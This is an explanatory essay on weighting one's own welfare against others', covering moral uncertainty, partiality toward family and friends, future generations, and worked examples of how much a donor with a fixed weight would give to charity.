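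Answers may also change with the harm. Someone who weighs their own welfare five times as heavily as a stranger's should take a shock to spare six strangers the same shock, and should also die to save six strangers. Few people who accept the first would accept the second. Those who accept only the first must either revise one of their answers or give up a constant weight. Someone who believes that moral beliefs are justified by how well they fit together will see this adjustment as the method working properly, but the number then depends on which cases a person trusts most.

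### Uncertainty between egoism and impartiality

The conflict between the two ends of the scale can be used to set a weight. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* describes a decision-maker who has some credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each of several theories about what to do. It proposes treating this like any other uncertainty, by multiplying an option's value under each theory by the credence in that theory and adding the results.

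Suppose Ana has a credence of p in egoism and 1 − p in impartial utilitarianism. Egoism values an option at u(self), and utilitarianism values it at u(self) + (sum of others' u). The expected value is therefore:

p × u(self) + (1 − p) × [u(self) + (sum of others' u)]

= u(self) + (1 − p) × (sum of others' u)

This is the usual formula with a = 1 − p. If Ana is 70 per cent confident in egoism, her weight is 0.3. On her free Saturday, resting is worth 10 to her and helping is worth 2 + 16 × 0.3 = 6.8, so she rests. If she thought the two theories were equally likely, she would be indifferent.

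Ana can use 0.3 as a compromise between 0 and 1 even if she is certain that it isn't the correct weight, just as a person who doesn't know which of two roads is flooded might take a slower third one. If she has some credence in each of several weights, she uses their average, weighted by her credence in each. The result will be the same for all strangers and at all scales, but it will change whenever an argument changes those credences.

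The calculation assumes that a unit of Ana's own welfare matters equally on both theories. Suppose instead that it matters k times as much on utilitarianism as on egoism. Then:

a = (1 − p) × k / [p + (1 − p) × k]

With p at 0.7, the weight a is 0.3 if k is 1, 0.81 if k is 10, and 0.04 if k is 0.1. One argument for k = 1 is that the two theories agree about which option is better in every choice that affects only Ana, so they may as well agree about how much is at stake. But they could rank the options the same way and still differ about the stakes. If an egoist puts all his concern on one person and a utilitarian spreads the same amount over 8 billion people, k is one in 8 billion and a is practically zero.

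A person could try to set k by giving the theories equal influence, for example by making the gap between the best and worst options the same size on each. But k would then depend on the options, so the weight would not be constant. On Ana's Saturday, both gaps are already 8 units, so k is 1 and her weight is 0.3. If she could instead give up 1 unit to bring 1 unit each to a thousand strangers, the gap would be 1 on egoism and 999 on utilitarianism, so k would be 1/999 and her weight would fall to about 0.0004.

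Keeping k at 1 has the opposite problem. Someone who is 99 per cent confident in egoism has a weight of 0.01, and would still give up the 1 unit for the thousand strangers, because 0.01 × 1,000 is 10. A theory that counts more people's welfare has more at stake, so it often determines the choice however unlikely the person thinks it is. The Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and Dealing* gives the example of a person with a 10 per cent credence in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries ought to give away much of what they have. That small credence determines how much she gives. In a more extreme example, the same reasoning implies that she should donate to a charity that reliably converts people to a religion she barely believes in, because on that religion saving one soul is incomparably more valuable than saving a life.

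Small credences can favour egoism too. On average utilitarianism, the value of a world is the average welfare of its people. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* considers a person who accepts this view, maximises expected value, and gives a tiny credence to solipsism, the hypothesis that nobody else exists. If there are 8 billion people, one more unit of welfare for Ana raises the average by one eight-billionth of a unit, but if she is the only person, it raises the average by a whole unit. With a credence of one in a billion in solipsism, her weight on others is about 0.11. With a credence of one in a million, it is about 0.0001. The paper leaves open whether this refutes average utilitarianism, gives a reason to change how people handle small probabilities, or is a new argument for egoism.

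The Happier Lives Institute prefers a different method, in which a person imagines a representative for each theory, gives each a share of her resources in proportion to her credence in that theory, and lets them trade. Before any trades, Ana would keep £700 of a spare £1,000 and give away £300. This prevents a very large number in one theory from determining how she uses all her money, but it isn't an altruism weight, because she would give the same £300 whether each pound did twice or two hundred times as much good for others as for her.

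### A range instead of a number

In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit distinguishes two points of view. From the impartial one, everyone's well-being matters equally. From a person's own point of view, they have stronger reasons to care about their own well-being and that of the people they love. Parfit thinks people have looked for more precision than there is. He doesn't expect a precise answer to what a person has most reason to do overall, because the two points of view can't easily be combined.

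His main example is an earthquake in which rescuers can save either your leg or the life of a stranger called Black. He thinks that if the choice were yours, you could rationally save your leg, because that would be much better for you, or Black's life, because you could rationally regard her well-being as mattering as much as your own. But if Black is young and can expect a good life, she could not rationally choose to die so that you keep your leg.

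Suppose that losing a life is 20 times as bad as losing a leg. Someone who saves their own leg rather than another person's life has a weight of at most 0.05, and someone who gives up their own life to save another person's leg has a weight of at least 20. Parfit's judgements then imply a very wide range of rational weights, which includes 1 and some weights of 0.05 or below but stops short of 20. In *Conflicting reasons*, Parfit (2016) holds, against Sidgwick, that there are truths about how strong self-interested and impartial reasons are relative to each other. He says these truths are imprecise, but that impartial moral reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones. *Non-conceptual normative pluralism and the dualism of practical reason* discusses the philosopher Sagdahl's view that moral and prudential reasons are not comparable at all. On that view, it is hard to explain why,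 all things considered, a person shouldn't let a child drown to keep their shoes dry.

Imprecision differs from a tie. Suppose that Ana has sufficient reason either to rest or to help her neighbours. If the reasons were exactly equal in strength, adding a small benefit for her neighbours, such as a cup of tea each, would oblige her to help. It seems more plausible that she could still do either.

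Having no exact weight also differs from not knowing what the weight is. If there were an exact weight between 0.05 and 1, and Ana thought every value equally likely, she could use the average, 0.525. Helping on Saturday would then be worth 10.4, and she should help. If there is no exact weight, there is nothing to average, and she may rest.

A range does allow the kind of waste described in the exchange-rate argument. Suppose that any weight from 0.05 to 1 is reasonable. On Monday Ana gives up 10 units to bring strangers 11, which requires a weight of at least 0.91. On Tuesday she refuses to give up 1 unit to bring strangers 15, which requires a weight of at most 0.07. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but if she had made the opposite choice both times, she would have been 9 units better off and the strangers 4 units better off. She can avoid this by picking a weight within the range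 and keeping to it. She would then have a reason to hold her weight constant, at least across offers like these, but no reason to pick that particular weight.

### Whether every number in between is arbitrary

A critic may argue that only weights of 0 and 1 can be justified, because 0 follows from the principle "only I count" and 1 from "everyone counts equally", while no principle explains why a weight should be 0.3 rather than 0.31.

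Even if there is no reason to prefer a weight of 0.3 to 0.31, there may still be good reasons to prefer both to 0 and to 1. A town council can show that a speed limit of 30 miles an hour is better than 5 or 100, and that it needs to choose some number, even though it can't show that 30 is better than 31. Similarly, someone who thinks that other people's suffering gives her reasons to act, and that her own life has a special claim on her, has grounds to reject both 0 and 1.

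Weights of 0 and 1 are not entirely free of the problem either. A weight of 1 depends on the unit of welfare, and choosing that unit takes the same kind of judgement as choosing 0.3. Egoism is safer, since a weight of 0 stays the same whatever the unit, but an egoist still has to explain why he counts all his own future years and no one else's.

Someone who derives the weight from her credences can explain an exact figure, such as 0.3, by saying that she is 70 per cent confident in egoism. But she will find it hard to say why she is not 69 per cent confident, and she still has to justify the unit that makes the two theories comparable.

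A defender might also claim that one weight is correct and nothing explains why, just as physicists accept constants of nature that no theory explains. But physicists can measure their constants and get the same result in different laboratories. People's considered judgements about a differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and nobody has proposed an instrument for determining which is right.

The speed limit comparison works best for someone who claims only that her weight is reasonable. Just as the council doesn't think a neighbouring town is mistaken to set a limit of 25, Ana can't say Ben is mistaken to use 0.2 when she uses 0.3. She may also revise her number on reflection, as a council may, but if she revises it with each new offer, she will again waste her sacrifices.

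## Deciding whether the weight may differ between people

Ana could settle on a weight of 0.3 for other people and still find it absurd to use the same figure for her sister as for a man she has never met. If she lets the weight differ, the formula becomes:

U = u(self) + a(sister) × u(sister) + a(friend) × u(friend) + a(stranger) × u(stranger) + …

Harsanyi's conditions allow the weight to differ between people, as long as each person's weight stays fixed. Edgeworth expected weights to fall with social distance, and the experiments on social discounting found that they do. But the fact that people commonly weight others this way doesn't justify it.

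### Keeping several weights coherent

Suppose Ana gives her sister a weight of 0.6, her friend Carla 0.3 and every stranger 0.01. She will let her sister lose 1 unit if Carla gains more than 2, and let Carla lose 1 unit if strangers gain more than 30 in total. Together, these rates commit her to letting her sister lose 1 unit if strangers gain more than 60 in total, since 2 × 30 = 60.

If she holds out for 100, she can do less good than she could have. On Monday she turns down an offer that would take 1 unit from her sister and give strangers 80. On Tuesday she lets her sister lose 1 unit so that Carla gains 2.1, and on Wednesday she lets Carla lose those 2.1 units so that strangers gain 65. Her sister has then lost 1 unit, Carla is back where she started, and the strangers have gained 65 units when they could have gained 80.

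This can't happen with one fixed weight per person, because the trade-off rate between any two people is the ratio of their weights. Favouring one's family is therefore consistent. The dispute is about whether anything justifies counting a sister sixty times as heavily as a stranger.

But relationships change, and a weight can follow either the person or the relationship. If it follows the relationship, it conflicts with the Pareto condition, as gratitude does. Suppose Ana always makes friends with whoever shares her office, and a coin toss will decide which of two new colleagues shares it next year. Before the toss, she would rather arrange a bonus for the one who will share her office than for the other, although each colleague has an even chance of the bonus either way. She can avoid the conflict by fixing each colleague's weight now, while both are strangers, but she will want to change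 one of the weights once she has made a friend. Few decisions depend on who will become a friend, so weights that follow relationships rarely cause this conflict, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support letting them do so.

### Reasons for favouring some people

The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save only one of several people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Someone might defend saving her by saying that morality permits a man to save his wife in situations of this kind. Williams thought that her being his wife should be reason enough, and that a husband who also needed this justification would have "one thought too many".

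The formula describes which outcomes the husband prefers, so it doesn't require him to think about weights. The case also doesn't show that his wife's weight should be large. She and the stranger are in equal danger, so a weight 1 per cent above the stranger's would be enough to favour saving her, and even someone who counted both equally could save her without doing less good. To learn how large the extra weight should be, we would have to ask how many strangers he could have saved instead.

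Philosophers disagree about what gives us a reason to favor people close to us. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* illustrates three answers, drawn from the philosopher Simon Keller. Your parents are in one burning house, two strangers are in another, and you can reach only one house. Asked why you chose your parents, you might say that they are *my* parents, that they are my *parents*, or that they are Mike and Jean.

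The first answer, from Williams, is that people have projects that give their lives meaning, and caring for particular people is often among them. Lange points out a difficulty with this in *The Ethics of Partiality*. You wrong nobody by giving up a project like playing the drums, but a father who gives up on his children wrongs them.

The second answer is that relationships have a value of their own, which gives the people in them reasons that outsiders lack. Niko Kolodny defends a view of this kind. It explains why a weight might grow as a friendship deepens and fall after a betrayal. Keller objects that people who rush to help their parents are thinking about their parents, not the relationship. He prefers the third answer, that the reason comes from the person's value and the relationship only enables you to respond to it. Strangers have that value too, so Keller needs to explain why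 you may do less for them. Lange reports the worry that Keller's view would leave strangers with no claim on you.

Keller also argues that partiality is good for the person who receives it. A child gains something from having her own father at her bedside that a kind nurse couldn't give her. This is true, but it increases the benefit, not the weight on her welfare, so someone who gave every child's welfare equal weight would also send the father.

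None of these accounts yields a number, but they suggest which way a weight should move, and common sense adds detail. Lange describes three ways in which duties to people close to us are stronger than duties to strangers. You must make greater sacrifices to help your brother, and you must often help him first even if a stranger's need is more urgent. A set of weights can represent both. But you may also sometimes harm one person to help your sister when it would be wrong to do so to help a stranger. The formula can't represent that, because it doesn't distinguish harming someone from failing to help them.

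Giving some people more weight than others can also harm those who get less. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each give the others a weight of 0.1. Ana has a free afternoon in which she could bring Carla 10 units or Ben 3. With these weights, Carla's gain counts for 1 and Ben's for 0.3, so Ana helps Carla. Then Ana and Ben become close and raise their weights on each other to 0.6. Ben's gain now counts for 1.8, so Ana helps him instead. Samuel Scheffler, who named this the distributive objection, noted that someone in Ben's position already has the pleasure of the friendship and now gets the help as well. One reply is that Ana owes Ben more but owes Carla no less than before. Ana's weight on Carla is still 0.1, but Carla loses the 10 units she would have received.

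### Partiality as a policy for doing good

An impartialist can accept most of this behaviour without accepting the weights. Sidgwick pointed out that most people have the power or knowledge to do much good to only a few others, so it is best if they concentrate their kindness on those few. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, developed the point about knowledge, arguing that an act's merit depends on its likely results and that people can predict much better what will help a friend than what will help a stranger. Peter Railton held that only impartial reasons are fundamental, but that people who love their families do more good than people who calculate which acts would do the most good.

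On this view the standard gives everyone a weight of 1, and Ana's 0.6 and 0.01 are rules of thumb. So if it becomes easier to help people far away, the impartialist should favour her family less, whereas someone who thinks that sisterhood itself justifies the 0.6 need not.

Helping distant strangers has become much easier since Sidgwick's day. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿?*, considers a parent who can buy her child an expensive present, or buy a cheap one the child will like well enough and donate the difference to a charity for children in extreme poverty. Suppose the better present adds 1 unit to her child's welfare and the donation would add 200 to other children's. She might be sure of the 1 unit, because she knows her child well, and give the charity only a one-in-four chance of success. The donation's expected benefit is then 50 units, still 50 times that of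 the better present. Mogensen takes common sense to allow the present anyway, which means allowing weights hundreds or thousands of times higher for one's own child. Jackson's argument can't support such weights.

A defender of the policy could say that parents can't adjust their love case by case. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes an extreme example. Two strangers each have four children in mortal danger, and each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both love their children, they will probably save two children in total when they could have saved six. Parfit thought it is better on the whole for parents to love their children this much, even if fewer children are saved in such a case. But a parent who buys the cheaper present doesn't have to love her child any less. The policy argument justifies partial feelings, and partial conduct where the two are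 hard to separate, but it doesn't justify most spending on luxuries.

In *Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, the philosopher Michael Smith imagines a man called Bloggs who has $100 to give away. Bloggs believes that a stranger would benefit slightly more from it than his own child would, and that nothing else depends on the choice. He gives the money to his child, though he isn't short of information and believes this does slightly less good. Anyone who still thinks he acts well must believe either that he should give his child's welfare more weight than the stranger's, or that he may do a little less than the best.

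A more general complaint is that the policy argument gives the wrong reason. Keller says it would be "depressing" if people who act out of love were systematically mistaken about why they should. Impartialists answer that a person can have a justified motive without thinking about what justifies it. For example, a nurse may wash her hands out of habit, and the habit is good because it removes germs. Lange thinks this debate is at an impasse.

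### Two parents and two children

Parfit argued in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979), and again in his book, that if everyone follows a morality of partial aims, everyone may achieve those aims less well.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a child and cannot communicate. Each can give their own child 10 units or the other's child 15. Each weights the welfare of their own child at 1 and the other's at 0.5, and nothing else is at stake.

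| Ana helps | Ben helps | Ana's child gets | Ben's child gets | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own child | His own child | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Her own child | Ana's child | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Ben's child | His own child | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Ben's child | Ana's child | 15 | 15 | 22.5 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana does better by her own standard if she helps her own child, because 10 is more than 0.5 × 15 = 7.5. The same is true of Ben. Each child therefore gets 10, when each could have had 15 if the parents had helped each other's children. Both parents value this outcome at 15 and the alternative at 22.5, so the complaint doesn't rely on an impartial standard. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs go to the parents' children instead of the parents.

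With a weight above two thirds, both parents would help the other's child and the problem would disappear. But at any weight below 1, the problem recurs for some pair of options. At 0.5, the parents lose out whenever the other child's gain is between 10 and 20 units, and at 0.1 whenever it is between 10 and 100.

Parfit thought that two-person cases were rare and larger ones very common. Suppose ten poor families, each with one child, fish the same lake. If one parent limits their catch, their own child loses 10 units, but the extra fish left in the lake bring each of the ten children 3 units. The parent's child loses 7 on balance, and the other nine gain 27 in total. If all ten parents limit their catch, each child gains 20. A parent will do so unprompted only if they give the other children's welfare more than 7/27, or about 0.26, of the weight they give their own child's.

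He proposed a modest revision to common-sense morality. Ideally, all the parents should do what is best for all their children. When some won't, each should still do their part if enough others will. "Enough" is the smallest number whose joint effort leaves their own children better off than if nobody had contributed. At the lake that number is four, since with three contributors each child would gain 9 units but each contributor's child would lose 10.

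An egoist can dismiss the same result, because egoism only advises individuals. Parfit held that a morality can't, because it is supposed to tell us how we should all act. Adams doubts that the result shows a morality has failed. One reason is that partial duties often concern more than somebody's interests. A lawyer should promote her client's interests largely because she must keep faith with him, so it isn't clear that she better achieves her own moral aims whenever his interests are better served. Parfit had anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that even if each parent's aim is to care for their child personally, two parents may each be able to help the other do more of that.

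Adams also reports Arthur Kuflik's objection that common-sense morality needs no revision here. It already tells the fishermen to agree on limits if they can, and condemns a parent who lets his children benefit from everyone else's restraint. Parfit later granted the point. On Kuflik's view, Ana can keep her weight at 0.5 and still do what is best for both children, because she can keep an agreement without caring more about Ben's child.

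*Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (Hammerton 2020) proposes building the cooperation into each person's ranking of outcomes. Ana would rank the outcome in which both parents cooperate above every other, including the one in which both parents help her child. This solves the problem, but a constant weight of 0.5 can't produce that ranking. Ana prefers 15 for each child to 25 for her own only if 15 + 15*a* is more than 25, so her weight *a* must be above two thirds. If Ben isn't going to cooperate, she goes back to 0.5. Her weight on his child would then depend on his conduct, so it wouldn't be constant across circumstances. Keeping the weight at 0.5 and adding a rule about cooperation seems simpler.

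The argument also applies only to people who can return the help. It does not cover a family in another country that will never be able to help Ana's daughter. If Ana gives up 10 units for her daughter so that this family's child gains 15, her daughter loses 10 and gets nothing back. Adams says that Parfit's revision does not affect the cases where common-sense morality and impartial morality disagree most. Parfit accepted that someone who believes in special duties could stop short of giving everyone's children equal weight.

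Impartial morality has a related difficulty. Smith argues that if many people tried to maximise the good impartially, they would have to give up the projects and attachments that make their lives worth living, and everybody would be worse off. The harm would come from these losses rather than from a failure to cooperate.

### Which differences can justify a weight

If partial weights can be justified at all, we still need to know which differences between people justify them. Arneson observes that most people think they must favour those near and dear to them, but that it is controversial, or at least unclear, whether they must also favour fellow citizens, neighbours and distant kin. One way to investigate this is to change a single feature and keep the rest the same.

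Distance is a poor basis for varying the weight. If Ana's brother moves to New Zealand, she doesn't care less about how his life goes. Parfit remarks that nobody thinks we should discount the effects of our acts by some percentage per yard. People usually live near those they have reason to favour, so distance often coincides with something that matters, but using distance as a stand-in would give Ana's brother too little weight and an unpleasant neighbour too much.

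Visibility seems no better a reason for giving someone more weight. When Ana sees a child in trouble, she learns that the need is real, and perhaps that nobody else is there to help. These facts affect how much good she can expect to do, so they belong in the calculation of benefits. Once she has allowed for them, it is hard to see why a photograph of the child should increase the weight she gives to the child's welfare.

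Friendship is a much better reason to give someone extra weight, since friends have a history and have come to rely on each other. Shared projects may also justify it. Lange mentions the suggestion that they can create duties that a private hobby can't. Someone who has spent ten years building a clinic with a partner owes him more than she would owe an equally good doctor elsewhere.

Kinship is harder to separate from upbringing. Suppose a DNA test reveals that Ana has a 40-year-old half-sister she has never met. Philosophers disagree about whether the biological tie itself gives Ana a reason to favour her. If Ana's sense of obligation depends on whether the two get on, it comes mostly from their history together. Few people would give an adopted brother she grew up with a lower weight just because he isn't genetically related to her.

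Nationality falls somewhere in between. Fellow citizens pay for one another's schools and hospitals and live under laws they make together, so they have more of a relationship than distance alone creates. Kolodny notes that people who have never met can also feel bound by a shared experience, such as fighting in the same war. But the tie is thin, and anyone who uses it to justify a higher weight has to explain why shared race wouldn't justify one just as well. If the explanation is that citizens share institutions, it supports a higher weight for immigrants who pay into them and a lower one for citizens who have lived abroad since birth.

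Parfit thought that special relations make no difference to the wrongness of inflicting grave harm. For example, if the United States government expected fallout from a planned nuclear test to kill several people, he thought it would be wrong to move the test to the Indian Ocean on the ground that foreigners' deaths count for less. Mogensen rejects the general claim with a version of the trolley problem. Many people think you may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but far fewer would say so if the one were your own child. The judgements about the nuclear test and the child are compatible if being someone's parent justifies a much higher weight than being their compatriot.

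A few philosophers, including Lange, also argue that we may count an adversary for less than a stranger. An impartialist might say that an adversary who has behaved badly deserves less from everybody, which would require no personal weight.

### People born later

Many people would favour their own great-grandchildren over a stranger's, even though they share no history with them. Economists who evaluate policies with distant effects often give people's welfare less weight the further in the future it occurs. The percentage by which the weight falls each year is called the rate of pure time preference, written δ. William Nordhaus used 1.5 per cent in his work on climate change. Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent, and only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. At 1.5 per cent, a person's welfare 500 years from now counts for about 1/1,710 as much as the same welfare today.

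Most moral philosophers reject weighting people's welfare by date of birth, because they think that when someone is born doesn't make their needs less pressing. Mogensen replies that a person can give some people less weight without thinking that they matter less. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't expect everyone else to care about her most. On the view he calls discounting for kinship, each generation may favour its children, its grandchildren somewhat less, and so on for more distant descendants.

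Parfit had considered the idea and accepted part of it, but argued that it couldn't support a constant discount rate. Even a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today, and under a constant rate one eventually would. The same happens in the chain of parents discussed by Bergstrom, in which each generation counts its children's overall utility at 0.9. If a living stranger has a weight of 0.01, the 44th generation falls below it.

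A schedule that respects Parfit's condition has two parts:

weight on generation n = s + t × dⁿ

Here s is the weight on a stranger, t is the extra weight for kinship, and d is the fraction of that extra weight that remains after each generation. With s = 0.1, t = 0.8 and d = 0.5, Ana's children have a weight of 0.5, her grandchildren 0.3, and the next two generations 0.2 and 0.15. The weights keep falling but never reach 0.1.

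The drawback is that successive generations will disagree about plans. Suppose Ana can leave money in a trust that will give 10 units to the third generation or 15 to the fourth. She values these at 2 and 2.25, so she chooses the fourth. When the second generation takes over the trust, the same people are its children and grandchildren, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The options are now worth 5 and 4.5, so the new trustees prefer to give the money to their children. Some economists and philosophers regard such reversals as irrational. Mogensen answers that they would be a fault in one person with a single outlook, but here different people with different loyalties are choosing, so nobody has contradicted themselves.

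Kinship gives people a reason to favour only their own descendants, so it has limited bearing on climate policy. Most people in rich countries are no more closely related to the people now living in poor countries than to those who will live there later, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer helping the present inhabitants. Mogensen suggests that the living might act as a group when they face a global problem. He imagines two mothers, strangers to each other, who can save two of three drowning people only by working together. Each is the mother of one of the three. Each has a reason to favour only her own child, but together they have most reason to save both children. Living people as a group might likewise favour the next generation, since every member of it is somebody's child. Mogensen concedes that a parent's reason doesn't automatically pass to any group the parent belongs to, and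 he leaves open how the group comes to have one.

Even then, the discount is limited. Mogensen asks how many living strangers a person may treat as together counting for less than one of their own. Letting one outweigh 1,710 strangers seems to him excessive clan loyalty, and he thinks it plausible that the weight on later generations should never fall below 1/500. At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year, the weight would reach that floor after about 417 years and stay there. A billion people living a thousand years from now would then together count for as much as two million people alive today.

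## Working out how much to give under a fixed weight

A person who has settled on a weight can work out how much money to give. Suppose Maya has an income of $100,000 and can give to a charity that helps a very large number of people, each living on $1,000 a year. She puts a weight of 0.02 on their welfare. Assume that a given percentage rise in income adds the same welfare for everyone, so that welfare is the natural logarithm of income. One more dollar then adds about 1/income units of welfare, which is 0.001 units for someone with $1,000 and 0.00001 units for someone with $100,000.

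The charity turns each dollar it receives into k dollars of benefit for the recipients. If it spends half of every donation on offices and salaries, k is 0.5. If it buys something worth more to the recipients than it cost, such as a cheap treatment that lets them go back to work, k can be well above 1.

When Maya considers giving one more dollar, she compares two amounts:

her loss = 1 / (her remaining income)

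the value she puts on the recipients' gain = a × k / 1,000

She keeps giving as long as the gain is worth more to her than the loss, and stops when the two are equal:

remaining income = 1,000 / (a × k)

- With k = 1, a dollar given is worth 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002 to her. Her first dollar costs her only 0.00001, so she gives it. Each further dollar costs her a little more than the last, and when she has $50,000 left the cost reaches 0.00002. She gives $50,000.
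- With k = 10, a dollar given is worth 0.0002. She stops when she has $5,000 left, so she gives $95,000.
- With k = 0.1, a dollar given is worth 0.000002, which is less than even her first dollar costs her. She would need an income above $500,000 before she gave anything.

The calculation assumes there are many recipients. If Maya spreads $50,000 over a million people, each gets 5 cents and still has about $1,000, so her last dollar does about as much good as her first. A single recipient would quickly become less poor, so each further dollar would do less good. With k = 1, she would give him $980 and stop, because he would then have $1,980, which is 2 per cent of what she had left. With a hundred recipients she would give about $33,000, and with a thousand about $48,000.

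The case of one recipient is close to the economist Gary Becker's model of altruism, in which the altruist's utility depends on the other person's utility as well as on her own consumption. As David Friedman explains in *The Economics of Altruism*, she gives until another dollar is worth as much to her in his hands as in her own. The two incomes then work like a single pot that she divides. Maya's pot is $101,000, and she keeps about 98 per cent of it. If she got a $10,000 raise, $196 of the raise would go to the recipient. Even a selfish recipient therefore has a reason to care about her income. If he could give up $500 to raise it by $1,500, the pot would grow by $1,000 and he would be about $20 better off.

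### Where a raise goes

With many recipients, the amount Maya keeps doesn't depend on her income. If she gets a $10,000 raise, she still keeps $50,000, and her gift rises from $50,000 to $60,000. If her pay falls by $10,000, she gives $10,000 less. In effect, she has set herself a salary and gives away whatever she earns above it. The same holds for any curve where each dollar adds less welfare than the one before, not just the logarithm, because a raise does not change the income at which her last dollar is worth as much to her as to the recipients.

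The social scientist Howard Margolis used this result in 1982 to object to Becker's model. In *More on Altruism*, Friedman illustrates it with a donor who earns $100,000 and gives $10,000 to the Red Cross, which serves ten thousand people. After he gets a $10,000 raise, each dollar he spends on himself is worth less to him, so he gives another $1,000. That adds only ten cents to each recipient's income, which hardly changes the value of giving more, so he keeps giving until almost the whole raise is gone. Friedman agrees with Margolis that real donors don't do this, but gives no figures.

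The available figures support Margolis. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, report that individuals in the United States gave around 2 per cent of their disposable income to charity from 1970 to 2010. The share stayed between 1.7 and 2.4 per cent, although average incomes roughly doubled after inflation. Suppose a person with a constant weight gives $2,000 out of $100,000. If her income doubled, she would still keep $98,000 and would give $102,000, or 51 per cent. If it fell by 2 per cent, she would give nothing.

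A defender of the model could reply that recipients also became richer. If their incomes had doubled too, Maya would keep twice as much and the share she gave would not change. This might explain a steady share over forty years, but not over a single year in which a donor gets a raise and the recipients' incomes stay the same. National averages are also a rough test. They don't show what any one donor did with a raise, and many donors were probably not trying to raise anybody's income, since religious organisations received more than any other kind of charity.

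People with a constant weight might still be right to give as the formula predicts, even if hardly anyone does, because Margolis was objecting to a description of donors. But his objection applies to a person who gives a tenth of her income, keeps most of every raise, and explains her giving by saying that she counts a stranger's welfare at about a hundredth of her own. If that weight explained her giving, she would give the raises away.

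### When somebody else gives

*Selfishness, Altruism and Rationality, Part 1* (2010), a Crawl Across the Ocean blog post on Margolis's book, describes a second example of his. Smith is about to give $10 to his favourite charity when he learns that someone else has just given it $10. If he only wanted the charity to have $10 more, he would now keep his money, but hardly anyone reacts like that.

Maya wouldn't either. If the charity has ten thousand recipients, a stranger's $10 adds a tenth of a cent to each one's income, and she cuts her own gift by about 5 cents. The example is a bigger problem for donors who give little out of a raise. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, explain that if a donor cares only about what the charity achieves, the total she wants it to have depends on her income plus other people's gifts. A stranger's $10 is therefore like a $10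 raise that she has already given away. If she would have given only 20 cents of such a raise, she cuts her own gift by $9.80.

A person whose only motive is the recipients' welfare must therefore either give away most of a raise or withdraw most of her gift when others give. Ordinary donors seem to do neither, so changing the size of the weight won't make the model fit them.

Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found a further problem. If people give only out of concern for recipients, the fraction who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows. In Maya's case, if other donors raised every recipient's income to $2,000, she would want to keep $100,000 and would stop giving. Only richer or more altruistic people would continue. Andreoni therefore doubts that the model describes organisations like the American Red Cross.

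### When the charity becomes more efficient

Maya's gift also depends heavily on k, rising from nothing to 95 per cent of her income as k increases from 0.1 to 10. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, calls a problem of this kind the "Wrong Facts Objection". He directs it at Scheffler's prerogative, but it applies equally to a fixed weight, since letting people count their own losses 90 times over leads to the same gift as a weight of 1/90 on other people's welfare.

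Mulgan imagines a well-off woman called Affluent who is deciding whether to give to Oxfam. She has heard a rumour that the good Oxfam does with each dollar has changed drastically, but doesn't know whether it is true. In Normal Oxfam nothing has changed, and Mulgan supposes that she ought to give 10 per cent of her income. In Superefficient Oxfam each dollar does ten times as much good, so she must keep giving until giving up one more dollar would be ten times as great a sacrifice as it is at the point where she could stop in Normal Oxfam. In Inefficient Oxfam each dollar does a tenth as much good, so she may keep money for things that are only a tenth as valuable to her as those she could keep it for in Normal Oxfam.

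Suppose Affluent earns $100,000 and her welfare is the logarithm of her income. If she gives 10 per cent of her income in Normal Oxfam, her weight on other people's welfare is 1/90, or about 0.011. With the same weight, she gives $91,000 in Superefficient Oxfam and lives on $9,000. She gives nothing in Inefficient Oxfam, and would also give nothing if Oxfam were only a tenth less efficient than in Normal Oxfam.

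Mulgan accepts that efficiency should make some difference, but he thinks a difference this large makes Affluent "totally a hostage to fortune". He also thinks a fixed weight can demand too little as well as too much. In Inefficient Oxfam, her first dollar would do the recipients ten times as much good as it does her, yet under the fixed weight she owes them nothing.

Two points weaken this. First, Affluent can act without knowing which story is true. If she thinks the three equally likely, she can use their average efficiency, 3.7 times the normal level, and give about $75,700. But that figure is high mainly because of the Superefficient case, so an unconfirmed rumour could still lead her to give away most of her income. Second, the logarithm exaggerates the change. If a dollar's value fell with the square of income, so that doubling someone's income cut it to a quarter, she would give about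 $71,500 in Superefficient Oxfam instead of $91,000, which is still seven times her normal gift.

The weight limits the giver's sacrifice even less when she can do an enormous amount of good. In a blog post from the Uehiro Centre at Oxford, Superman could do an astronomical amount of good by spending his life operating a turbine. Even if he gave his own interests somewhat more weight than other people's, the result would be the same.

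### Accepting the sacrifice

Some philosophers would accept these results. Mulgan cites Shelly Kagan and Peter Singer as thinking that morality simply is very demanding. They could add that an altruist is right to care about how much good a gift does. If Affluent would give a stranger $100 for a meal, she should expect to give much more to save his life.

A weaker version of this reply is that a theory needs to give sensible answers only in the actual world, whatever it implies about imaginary charities. Mulgan answers that a theory should give the right results for the right reasons, and that we can check its reasons only by considering other cases. His cases are also quite ordinary, since charities do become more or less effective.

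Someone who accepts the result has no guaranteed limit on what she may lose. If k rose to 50, Maya would keep only $1,000, the same income as the people she was helping, although she values their welfare at a fiftieth of her own. Above 50 she would be poorer than they are. She could protect herself by choosing a lower weight. A weight of 0.0004 would let her keep $50,000 when k is 50, but with that weight she would give nothing unless k was above 25.

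The other replies either replace the rule or add to it. The table compares them for a person who earns $100,000. Each rule is calibrated so that she gives about a tenth of her income when k is 1.

| Rule | Gift if k = 0.1 | Gift if k = 1 | Gift if k = 10 | Given from a $10,000 raise, if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weight of 1/90 | $0 | $10,000 | $91,000 | $10,000 |
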